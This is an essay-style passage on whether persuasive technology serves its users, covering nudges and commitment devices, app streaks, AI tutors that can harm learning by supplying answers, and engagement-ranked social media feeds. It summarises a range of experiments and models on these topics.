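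A second experiment, with 500 participants, tested each part of the pause separately. The option to turn back had the largest effect, and the delay had a smaller one. A message encouraging people to deliberate had no effect. The users already had reasons to turn back and needed a moment to act on them, so good influence doesn't always have to supply reasons.

Prompts can become less effective as people get used to them. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja et al., 2019) reports a six-week study in which an app randomly decided, up to five times a day, whether to suggest some activity to each of 44 adults. At the start, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 66%. Over the whole study, the average increase was 14%, which could have been chance.

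In one longer trial, AI coaching worked about as well as human coaching. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis et al., 2025) compared an AI-led program with remote programs led by human coaches, randomly assigning 368 American adults with prediabetes and excess weight to one or the other. The AI program used an app and a digital scale, and its software learned which notifications to send each person about food, exercise and weight. After 12 months, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had reached the program's target, a combination of goals for weight, activity and blood sugar. More people started the AI program (93.4% against 82.7%) and more finished it (63.9% against 50.3%).

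The app did about as well as the human programs, though the trial doesn't rule out that it was up to 8 percentage points worse. The trial had no group without coaching, so the 31.7% includes people who would have reached the target alone. Earlier trials had shown that intensive human coaching prevents diabetes, so the app probably helps too. The participants had also signed up to improve their weight and blood sugar.

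Commitment devices put more at stake. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which they deposited money for six months and lost it if a urine test then showed nicotine. Only 11% accepted. But smokers who were offered the account, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the comparison group, and the difference remained in surprise tests after a year.

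People can also choose the wrong commitment. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular installments and let each person set the penalty for missing them. The plan raised savings considerably on average, yet 55% of those who took it up defaulted and paid the penalty, most likely because they had set it too low to make themselves keep up the installments. Many were worse off for having signed up, even though they had chosen the goal, the method and the penalty themselves.

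### Streaks and the app's own interest

A streak is harder to judge than a time limit because the company profits when the streak works. The company that runs Maya's tutor earns money from subscriptions or advertising only if she keeps coming back, which the streak gets her to do. So far the streak serves both of them, since she can't learn a language without practicing.

As a language learner's streak grows, the pressure to open the app increases even if the benefit doesn't. If she misses a lesson on day 5, she loses a streak of 4 days, and if she misses one on day 200, she loses a streak of 199. The lesson itself teaches her about as much on either day. She can relieve the pressure with the shortest and easiest exercise available, so she could do two-minute reviews for a year and keep her streak without learning much of the language.

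Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed them an intact streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. Keeping the streak had become a goal of its own. A streak can keep someone studying through a dull week, but it can also make her give up after one missed day, even though missing that day hardly affected what she knows.

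Software that learns which prompts work can widen the gap. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how the language app Duolingo chooses among reminder messages. Its algorithm favors the messages that have most often led to a lesson, and it holds back any that the user has seen recently, because repetition makes them less effective. Compared with a strong earlier system, it raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Both figures measure whether people come back. The algorithm would score a reminder that made learners feel guilty the same as one that made them curious if both led to the same number of lessons.

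We could find out whether a streak serves the learner or the company by looking at cases where their goals conflict. Suppose Maya spends a month with a family that speaks the language all day. She is learning faster than ever and doesn't need the app. A tutor designed to help her learn would pause her streak, while one designed to retain users would warn her at ten in the evening that she was about to lose it. Companies could also run a trial in which only some users see a streak, then give everyone a language test after a year, including those who quit. If the streak led people to use the app on more days but didn't raise their scores, the extra use served the company's goal.

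### What the four criteria say about letters and limits

The energy letters and the self-imposed time limits make a useful pair, because researchers have tested both in large trials.

| Criterion | Energy letters | Time limits on one's own apps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with life without it | A small gain on average, but a loss for many of the third who would refuse free letters | 22 fewer minutes a day, which helps if the person values what replaces them |
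| Endorsement on reflection | Most people want more letters after trying them | Likely, since people set the limits in advance and nobody paid them to |
| Autonomy | Open about what they compare, but they rely partly on guilt and serve a goal the household didn't set | Strong, as long as the person can change the limit later |
| Welfare | Positive on average, if what people would pay is a fair measure | Probably positive but small |

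The criteria conflict most over the letters. An economist can defend them because the average gain exceeds the cost, but the third of households that didn't want them can object that utilities sent them without asking, even though people could opt out. Allcott and Kessler considered having people sign up instead, but so few would do so that the gains would hardly improve. Better targeting would spare many of the households that don't want the letters, without requiring anyone to sign up.

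### Whether nudges manipulate

Critics' more general complaint about autonomy is that many nudges work because people aren't thinking. Someone who stays in a default pension plan out of inertia hasn't considered any reason for saving. Some accounts define manipulation as bypassing reason, so the default counts as manipulation under them even if she is glad of the money. Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention opt-out organ donation as a possible case of *beneficial* manipulation, but add that one could still call it harmful because it overrides people's deliberation.

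The usual defense of nudges, which Thaler and Sunstein illustrate with a cafeteria, is that choices have to be presented somehow. A form must either have a default or force people to choose, and forcing them is also a design decision. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all influence on choices, but a weaker one to someone who objects to a particular method. A cafeteria has to put something at the front, but it doesn't have to find out which arrangement best exploits hungry customers. The defense also doesn't cover influences that could be left out, such as sending a household a letter about its neighbors or telling Maya that her streak is in danger.

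Luc Bovens, a philosopher, argued in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark." If so, governments would have to choose between effective nudges and honest ones. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications that tested the same nudge with and without a message disclosing it. Disclosure did not weaken the nudges and on average seemed to strengthen them, though the strengthening disappeared when the analysis included only studies that had a group with no nudge. Defaults accounted for 88% of the effects, and only two publications reported field experiments. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that defaults need secrecy to work, but not to reject it for nudges that use guilt or streaks.

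Conti and colleagues also cite a finding in favor of nudges, that their effect depends on whether people already wanted the option but not on whether they are deciding quickly or deliberating. If that holds generally, many nudges help people do what they were already inclined to do, and it is hard to call that bypassing their judgment. It would also limit how much a nudge can help someone who doesn't yet want to change.

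Openness doesn't answer every objection. If a company announces that it has made a subscription hard to cancel, the subscription is still hard to cancel. Behavioral scientists call such obstacles *sludge*. Franklin and colleagues describe sludge as behavior-change techniques that serve whoever uses them instead of the person affected. Not every obstacle is sludge, though. The app one sec also works by adding an obstacle, but its users asked for it and can remove it.

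Dung argues that weak effects make nudges harder to justify, even though a nudge that hardly changes anyone's behavior might seem to pose little threat to their autonomy. A nudge that is half as effective brings half the benefit, but some of the objections to it lose less than half their force. A government that hides a nudge is no more transparent if the nudge fails, and trying to steer people by irrational means is somewhat disrespectful even when it doesn't work. Dung accepts that other objections, such as that a nudge makes people act against their real desires, may weaken along with the effect. The argument seems right for covert nudges, but it has little force against a dentist's reminder, because there is little to object to in one.

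### What consent to a goal covers

Users who choose a habit app's goal can't object that somebody else is imposing values on them, but they can still object to the app's methods. If Maya asks an app to get her to bed by eleven, it might lock her feed, dim the screen, message her sister each time she stays up, or exaggerate what losing ten minutes of sleep will do to her heart. She didn't agree to any of these by setting a bedtime, and she would probably accept some and reject others.

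Asking a user to approve each method works for a lock or a deposit, which she can understand before she agrees. It works less well for software that learns, because nobody knows at the start which messages it will end up sending. If she responds to shaming messages, the software will send them, and her general agreement to "personalized reminders" is poor evidence that she wanted them. It would be better to let her rule out categories in advance, such as guilt, false urgency and messages to other people, and to show her from time to time what the software has been sending and why.

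A commitment device raises a harder problem, since its purpose is to overrule Maya later. The lock would be useless if she could cancel it at five past eleven, but if she could never cancel it, a decision made on one bad evening would bind her for years. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's limits, which start the day after they are set, suggest a reasonable middle way. If canceling a limit also took effect the next day, Maya couldn't undo tonight's limit while tired but could still change tomorrow's once she had rested.

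A user's consent also doesn't show that the goal is good for her. The savers who lost money to penalties had consented to everything, and a user with an eating disorder may sincerely ask an app to help her eat less. An app that records her weight and meals has strong evidence that the goal is harming her, and it shouldn't keep helping her eat less just because she asked.

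## Tutoring

A lock on Maya's feed changes one habit, but her language tutor should change much more, including what she knows, what she can do and perhaps which books she enjoys. If she can't read the language any better after a year, the tutor has failed.

Good teaching changes people a lot, so a criterion that treats large changes as suspect needs a way to exempt it. Counterfactual divergence doesn't provide one, because it measures how large a change is, not whether it is good. We could exempt changes in ability and count only changes in what people want, but a good literature teacher changes that too. Or we could exempt changes that learners set out to make, like those of Callard's music student. That exemption would cover Maya, but not a ten-year-old in a compulsory math class.

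The obvious sign that tutoring helps is that the learner can do more on her own. Her work with the tutor is a poor guide to this, because the same help can improve the work while reducing what she learns from it.

### How help can reduce learning

Students learn by writing their homework, and an AI can produce the finished page without that learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model a student who divides his effort between reading about a topic and writing an essay on it. Both teach him something, and writing also improves the essay. If he uses AI as a tutor, he learns more from each minute of reading. If he has AI write the essay, his effort no longer improves it, so he has less reason to read or write and learns less.

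Suppose, with invented figures, that a student works on an essay for 30 minutes and learns one fact per minute, or 30 facts. If AI explanations raise the rate to 1.3 facts per minute, he learns 39. If the AI also writes the essay and he stops after 10 minutes, he learns only 13 from equally good explanations, though he may hand in the best essay of the three.

Designers of AI tutors try to keep students working. Some tutors give hints instead of solutions, some withhold the answer until the student has shown effort, and some stay locked until the student has attempted the problem.

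### After the AI is taken away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The Hechinger Report describes four 90-minute sessions, each on a different math topic. A teacher reviewed an earlier lesson, and all students then practiced on the same problems. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Then everyone took a test without AI.

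During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the hints. On the test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading that as a gain. Students with the hints seem to have learned about as much as students working alone, despite their much higher practice grades.

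Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. It saved them about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could have been chance. On a quiz taken without AI, they averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had more practice at this, typically running into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

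The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the programmers by how they used the AI. The groups that relied on it to write or fix their code averaged between 24% and 39%, while those that asked it to explain things averaged between 65% and 86%. Each group had two to seven members, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones might have learned more with any tool.

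*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a much larger group. In one experiment, 585 Americans worked on fractions, some with an AI that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 71% of those problems, and the comparison group solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. In an earlier experiment the AI group also skipped more of the final problems (20% against 11%), but in the 585-person experiment the difference in skipping could have been chance. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have lost interest once the work became harder. That would be a loss of effort, and a 15-minute session can't show whether it lasts.

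Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an immediate test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. Rule-breaking on that test may explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gap was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

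One likely reason for the difference is that most students in this experiment worked for the full 35 minutes, with or without AI. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading. With ordinary homework, a student who finishes early can do something else.

A tutor built for a particular course can do better still. Gregory Kestin and colleagues had students in a Harvard physics course learn one topic with an AI tutor and another in a class built around solving problems together. The students learned more with the tutor. One of the researchers, Kelly Miller, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught," so this was a demanding comparison. But the study measured learning right after the lesson, and students can forget most of a lesson by the final exam.

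Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners toward using the same AI to learn rather than to get answers. In four of the six, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. Withholding answers often helps, but a developer can't assume that it has worked.

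### Over months and years

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month trial in ten Taipei high schools, with results for 770 students learning Python. All of them had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made a substantial effort. For half, software also chose how hard the next problem should be, based partly on their conversations with the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On a written exam without AI, the students whose problems were chosen by software scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, equivalent to about two points on an IQ scale. The trial didn't test whether the chatbot itself helped, because everyone had it.

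The largest study of students left to themselves is much less encouraging. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county over 30 months, comparing those who started using AI with those who never did. Six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. For students who had used AI for two years or more, the estimated loss was 18% on the college entrance exam and 24% on the high school entrance exam.

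These students chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates. A student who was losing interest in school might have started using AI for that reason. The researchers reply that the two groups had almost identical scores until one group started using AI, and that such large drops were extremely rare among students who didn't use it. This reply is strong for the monthly exams but weaker for the entrance exams, because students take those only once or twice, so nobody can check whether the groups' scores were already diverging.

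About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so fast, and with such good marks, that the AI was probably doing it for them. The losses were concentrated among these students. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores, so AI did them little harm, but it doesn't seem to have helped them learn more. The estimated loss from five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by mid-2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

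*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from millions of records on a commercial math platform. The study covers nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It is not an experiment either, but it doesn't rely on students to report when they started using AI.

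### Good work, real skill and the feeling of having learned

The experiments measured what people could do with AI, what they could do afterward without it, and how much they thought they had learned. These measures can lead to different conclusions. All comparisons in this table are with people who had no AI.

| Experiment | Work done with AI | Later, without AI | Learners' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
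| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower | Did not think they had learned less |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Grades 127% higher | About the same | Too optimistic |
| Shen and Tamkin | No reliable saving of time | 50% against 67% on a quiz | Thought they had learned less |
| Contractor and Reyes | Better essays | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 a week later | No difference in how much they thought they knew |

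A company can most easily measure how many exercises students finish. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have far better than they show whether people are forming new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, makes the related point that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. To measure that skill, someone has to test students for an hour without AI, preferably some weeks later.

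The last column shows why a learner's approval at the time is weak evidence. Following a clear solution can feel much like being able to produce one. Half an hour of failed attempts feels wasted even when it teaches a lot. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving students in the Turkish experiment were too optimistic after using AI.

Learners can sometimes judge how AI has affected their learning, though. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked their students how much AI had raised or would have raised their scores. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points on average, close to the measured 3.9, while those who hadn't guessed 25.5. It makes sense to ask people whether they endorse a tutor after they have used it and seen how they do without it. If Maya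 still approves of her tutor after struggling through a phone call in the language, her approval is much better evidence than a five-star rating at the end of a lesson.

### Compared with which teacher?

On the counterfactual account, the same AI tutor can harm students, help them or make no difference, depending on the baseline. If we set the average test score of students who practiced without AI in the Turkish experiment to 100, students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 83 and those who used the AI tutor that gave hints scored about 100. The tutor made almost no difference compared with no AI, but raised scores by about 20% compared with the ordinary chatbot. If a good human tutor would have raised scores to 110, a school that replaced her with the AI tutor would have harmed its students.

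Researchers disagree about what to compare AI tutoring with. Contractor and Reyes favor studying as usual without AI, and object that comparing AI with another active method shows only its value relative to that method. Kestin and colleagues compared it with a well-taught class, and Chung and colleagues with a simpler version of their own tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) used two baselines, randomly assigning people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor while they prepared for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, defined as within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, so a modest difference in either direction is still possible.

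The right baseline depends on who is deciding. For a family that can't afford a human tutor, the alternative may be no tutor. A school thinking of dismissing its human tutors should compare the software with them. For a teacher in a place like the Chinese county, where about 80% of students already use chatbots, the main alternative to a restricted tutor is an unrestricted one.

Practicality can't be the only test, because a school could then lower the standard by neglecting its students. If a school stops teaching algebra, almost any software will be better than what its students would otherwise have. Beckers and colleagues' default utility helps because it can be set at the decent education children are entitled to. A tutor that leaves them well short of that can still be part of what harms them, even if the school had nothing better planned.

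### Children who can't yet judge

A thirteen-year-old whose chatbot does his geography homework will probably say he likes it. He knows how much he values a free evening, but not how much he might value geography, or a place at university, when he is twenty. In China the college entrance exam alone decides who gets in, so he will live with the consequences of a choice he made as a child. Strömberg and colleagues found larger losses among younger students than among older ones.

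Asking a boy about his tutoring after he grows up is less useful than asking an adult later about theirs, because the boy's education will have formed the standards by which he judges it. He will probably be glad if the tutor taught him to love mathematics, but he might also be content if it taught him that mathematics is for other people.

We can't avoid this by leaving children's preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions shape some preferences on purpose and most people accept it. Aristotle thought moral education should train desires through habit, and democracies expect schools to teach fairness and tolerance. In medicine, whether a patient's consent counts depends partly on his capacity to make the decision. If we apply the same idea to tutoring, a child's approval should carry more weight as he becomes able to judge what he is learning, and until then parents and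 teachers have to decide for him.

The changes tutoring makes in a child also need a limit, and a reasonable one is that they should leave him better able to question them later. Learning to read meets this standard even if he hates every lesson, because he can then find out what his teachers left out. A tutor that trained him to check every thought with it before trusting himself would fail, even if he was happy and got good grades. Adults also need some way to find out which of these is happening. Parents can meet a teacher and hear from other families, but they may never read the hundreds of conversations their child has with a tutoring program.

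### May a tutor refuse to give the answer?

The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment gave students the solutions they asked for. If we look only at whether it bypassed their judgment, it passes the autonomy criterion. The version with hints refused direct requests for solutions, which looks more paternalistic, but its students could do more on their own afterward.

When an adult signs up for a tutor, the tutor's refusal to do the work for her is part of the service. But it would be presumptuous for a general-purpose assistant to refuse to help a programmer at work for the sake of her learning, since she may have a deadline or already know the subject. Several chatbots now offer a separate learning mode, which lets users choose when to be taught. That works for people who know when they need to learn, but the students most inclined to hand over their homework are probably the least likely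 to switch it on.

If years of instant answers left people unable to keep working on a difficult problem, that would still damage their autonomy. Liu and colleagues worry about this, but their experiments are far too short to show that it happens.

### When losing a skill is a harm

Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, and few are worse off for it. Losing a skill harms someone only if she would have been better off keeping it. The same is true of a skill she never learns, such as the mathematics the Turkish students would have learned without the ordinary chatbot.

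Some skills matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues chose fractions for their experiments partly because children who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics. A student who never learns fractions will also have trouble following an AI's explanation of algebra. This may be why experts can hand over more work to AI than beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not.

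Other skills matter because people need them to check the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI writes more code, but that people will still need to read code and find its faults. These were among the skills that the group using AI in their study failed to learn. The reason to learn these skills weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes, but it will remain as long as a person is responsible for the result.

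A trade can be reasonable if someone knows what she is giving up and gets enough in return. The four programmers who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for those without AI, and scored 39% on the quiz. That may be a sensible trade for a program she will run only once, but saving three and a half minutes is too little in return when she is learning a library she will use every week for years. It is also safer to lose a skill she can relearn in an afternoon than one that took her ten years to learn. And giving up a skill doesn't have to mean giving up control of her life, since people have always relied on others for things they can't do themselves.

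Sometimes the person wants the skill itself. A translation app is enough if Maya only needs to order dinner on holiday, and she could spend her 40 minutes an evening on something else. But if she wants to read a novel in its original language, even a perfect translation doesn't give her that, and a tutor that translated every hard sentence for her would keep her from learning to read it herself.

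## Recommender feeds

Maya told her tutor which language she wanted to learn, but nobody asked her what she wanted from her feed. The software infers it from what she taps, watches and skips. Whether the feed serves her depends largely on how well those momentary choices match how she wants to spend her evenings.

### How a feed picks the next post

When Maya opens the app, the software can choose from far more posts than she could ever see, some from accounts she follows and many from strangers. For each candidate, it estimates how likely she is to react in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's reportedly predicted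 how long someone would watch a video and whether she would like it or comment on it. The software combines such predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. In simplified form,

score = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × P(*k*),

where P(*k*) is the probability of reaction *k* and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight the company gives it.

Suppose a feed gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. Maya has a 20% chance of liking a cooking video and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores (0.2 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.3. A gossip clip with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.04 × 10) = 0.5. The feed shows her the gossip clip first, although she is only half as likely to like it. Every reply has the same weight, even one calling the clip rubbish.

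This score covers only her reaction to the next post. Over a longer period, a feed can also gain by changing what she reacts to. Suppose Maya would watch 40 minutes of cooking videos a night or 30 minutes of gossip, but a week of gossip would give her a taste for it and raise that to 60 minutes. Over 30 evenings, cooking brings in 1,200 minutes and gossip brings in 7 × 30 + 23 × 60 = 1,590. Software that maximizes tonight's viewing would show her cooking, but software that maximizes the month's viewing would show her gossip. Gossip brings in more over the month only because it changes her tastes.

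A company can get the same result without software that plans ahead, if it tests several versions of its ranking and keeps whichever retains people best.

A long horizon can also work in Maya's favor. If clickbait makes people delete the app after a month, training the software on next month's use rather than the next click discourages clickbait.

### Longer sessions, worse evenings

A feed can also serve people badly without changing what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host kindly refills it, but the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach.

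In their model, each user is two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing what system 1 is like. Four numbers describe the situation:

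- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user gives up by spending time on one more item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

The expected length of a session, in items, is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

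and its expected net value to the user is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term of each formula covers the items she watches until she has had enough. The second covers the items system 1 keeps her watching after that. She gains nothing from those items and loses *W* on each. If *S* would be negative, she stays away, and both figures are zero.

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and the company makes its content increasingly moreish.

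| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A user's sessions can double in length while their value to her falls to zero. If she then quits, a company that has seen only rising engagement won't know why. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in its moreishness (how much consuming it makes the user want more), the content that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

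Suppose instead that the company had found videos that held her considered interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.95 with *p* at 0. Sessions would again last 20 items, but their net value would be 20. The company can't tell these two cases apart by session length.

Videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. If *v* rose steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the user would do best with *p* at about 0.68 and sessions of about 12 items. The longest sessions, of about 30 items, would still be worth nothing to her.

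The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but mistakes long sessions for happiness, so a charity that optimized its feed for viewing time could do the same damage. But the model assumes that system 2's preferences are the ones that count, and Bernheim's complaint about economists who always favor the long view applies here too.

The most common defense of feeds is that people can leave but keep coming back. In the model, this defense holds only if users predict their evenings correctly, in which case system 2 would never open an app that left them worse off. A user who thinks *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 expects a net value of 6 and gets −9, and she may make the same mistake every night.

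### What happens when researchers change the ranking

Researchers have changed what real users see in their feeds to measure how much feeds influence people. Most of these trials measured political attitudes, so they are better evidence about how feeds affect people's politics than about how they affect a taste for gossip.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (newest posts first) for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, polarization on issues and *affective polarization* (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other) did not change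 significantly. Another trial during that election, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason for caution about concluding that ranking doesn't affect what people think. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others.

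Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, among people who had been using the chronological feed, 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who didn't switch. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, the figures were 40% for those who gave it up and 41% for those who kept it. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

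The likely explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and that they kept following these accounts. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. So a chronological feed doesn't reliably show what someone would have seen without the algorithm, because the algorithm may have influenced whom they follow. A trial that only switches ranking off can therefore find no effect even when the ranking has had one.

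Another possible explanation is that people who seek out the chronological feed respond to an algorithm differently from people who never change the setting. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but can't rule out differences in personality.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of only one kind of post in the feed. A language model identified posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and a browser extension moved them down or added more of them. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the feed altered for the last seven. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the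 other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift to three years or more of the rise in partisan hostility in the United States, a figure that is large partly because the national average moves slowly.

In the largest test of this kind, which lasted six months, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The full effect may be larger, because the browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers and participants still saw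 the ordinary ranking on their phones.

How a feed ranks posts can change political attitudes, though the effect is usually small and sometimes undetectable. The change isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who changed her mind about Ukraine may have seen a good argument she would otherwise have missed.

### What users say they want to see

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten from the user's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They showed each user these tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one.

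Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Users rated the political tweets in the ranked feed as much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets of all kinds made users feel angrier and more anxious, but also a little happier.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. These ten tweets came from a pool of only about twenty, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Still, people evidently want some content that is bad for other people, and a feed that followed their stated wishes would show it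 to them.

A quick yes or no to a tweet is also far from endorsement on reflection. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) sought more considered judgments, through interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. Participants were asked to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Their own feeds used more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed, and they found them more satisfying. The study deliberately excluded people without a gap between what they wanted and what they did, so it doesn't show how common the gap is. People may also choose better news for an imaginary reader than for themselves.

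*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a browser extension that prompts YouTube Shorts users to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. The extension occasionally asks whether a user wants more videos like the one she is watching. If she dislikes a video-game clip after watching several, it offers to add games to a list of things to avoid. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behavior to steer YouTube's own recommendations. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, Compass users wanted 49.3% of the videos they were shown, compared with 20.3% for a group who could state preferences but only on their own initiative.

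With so few people, the size of that difference is very uncertain. The comparison group's behavior may be more informative. Its members almost never revised their preferences, and some forgot the tool existed, even though only a fifth of what they saw was what they wanted. So a company can't assume that users who leave their settings alone are content. One weakness of Compass is that software that suggests preferences may also help create them.

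On this evidence, many people would endorse having a ranked feed but reject much of what it shows them. None of the three studies asked people whether they were glad about how years of scrolling had changed their tastes, which is what we most want to know about Maya.

### Influence that users don't notice

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension made no difference to their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Among those who saw less hostility, the extension moved an average of 85 posts a day down the feed. If people can't notice a change of that size, they can't take it into account when they decide what to believe about their opponents.

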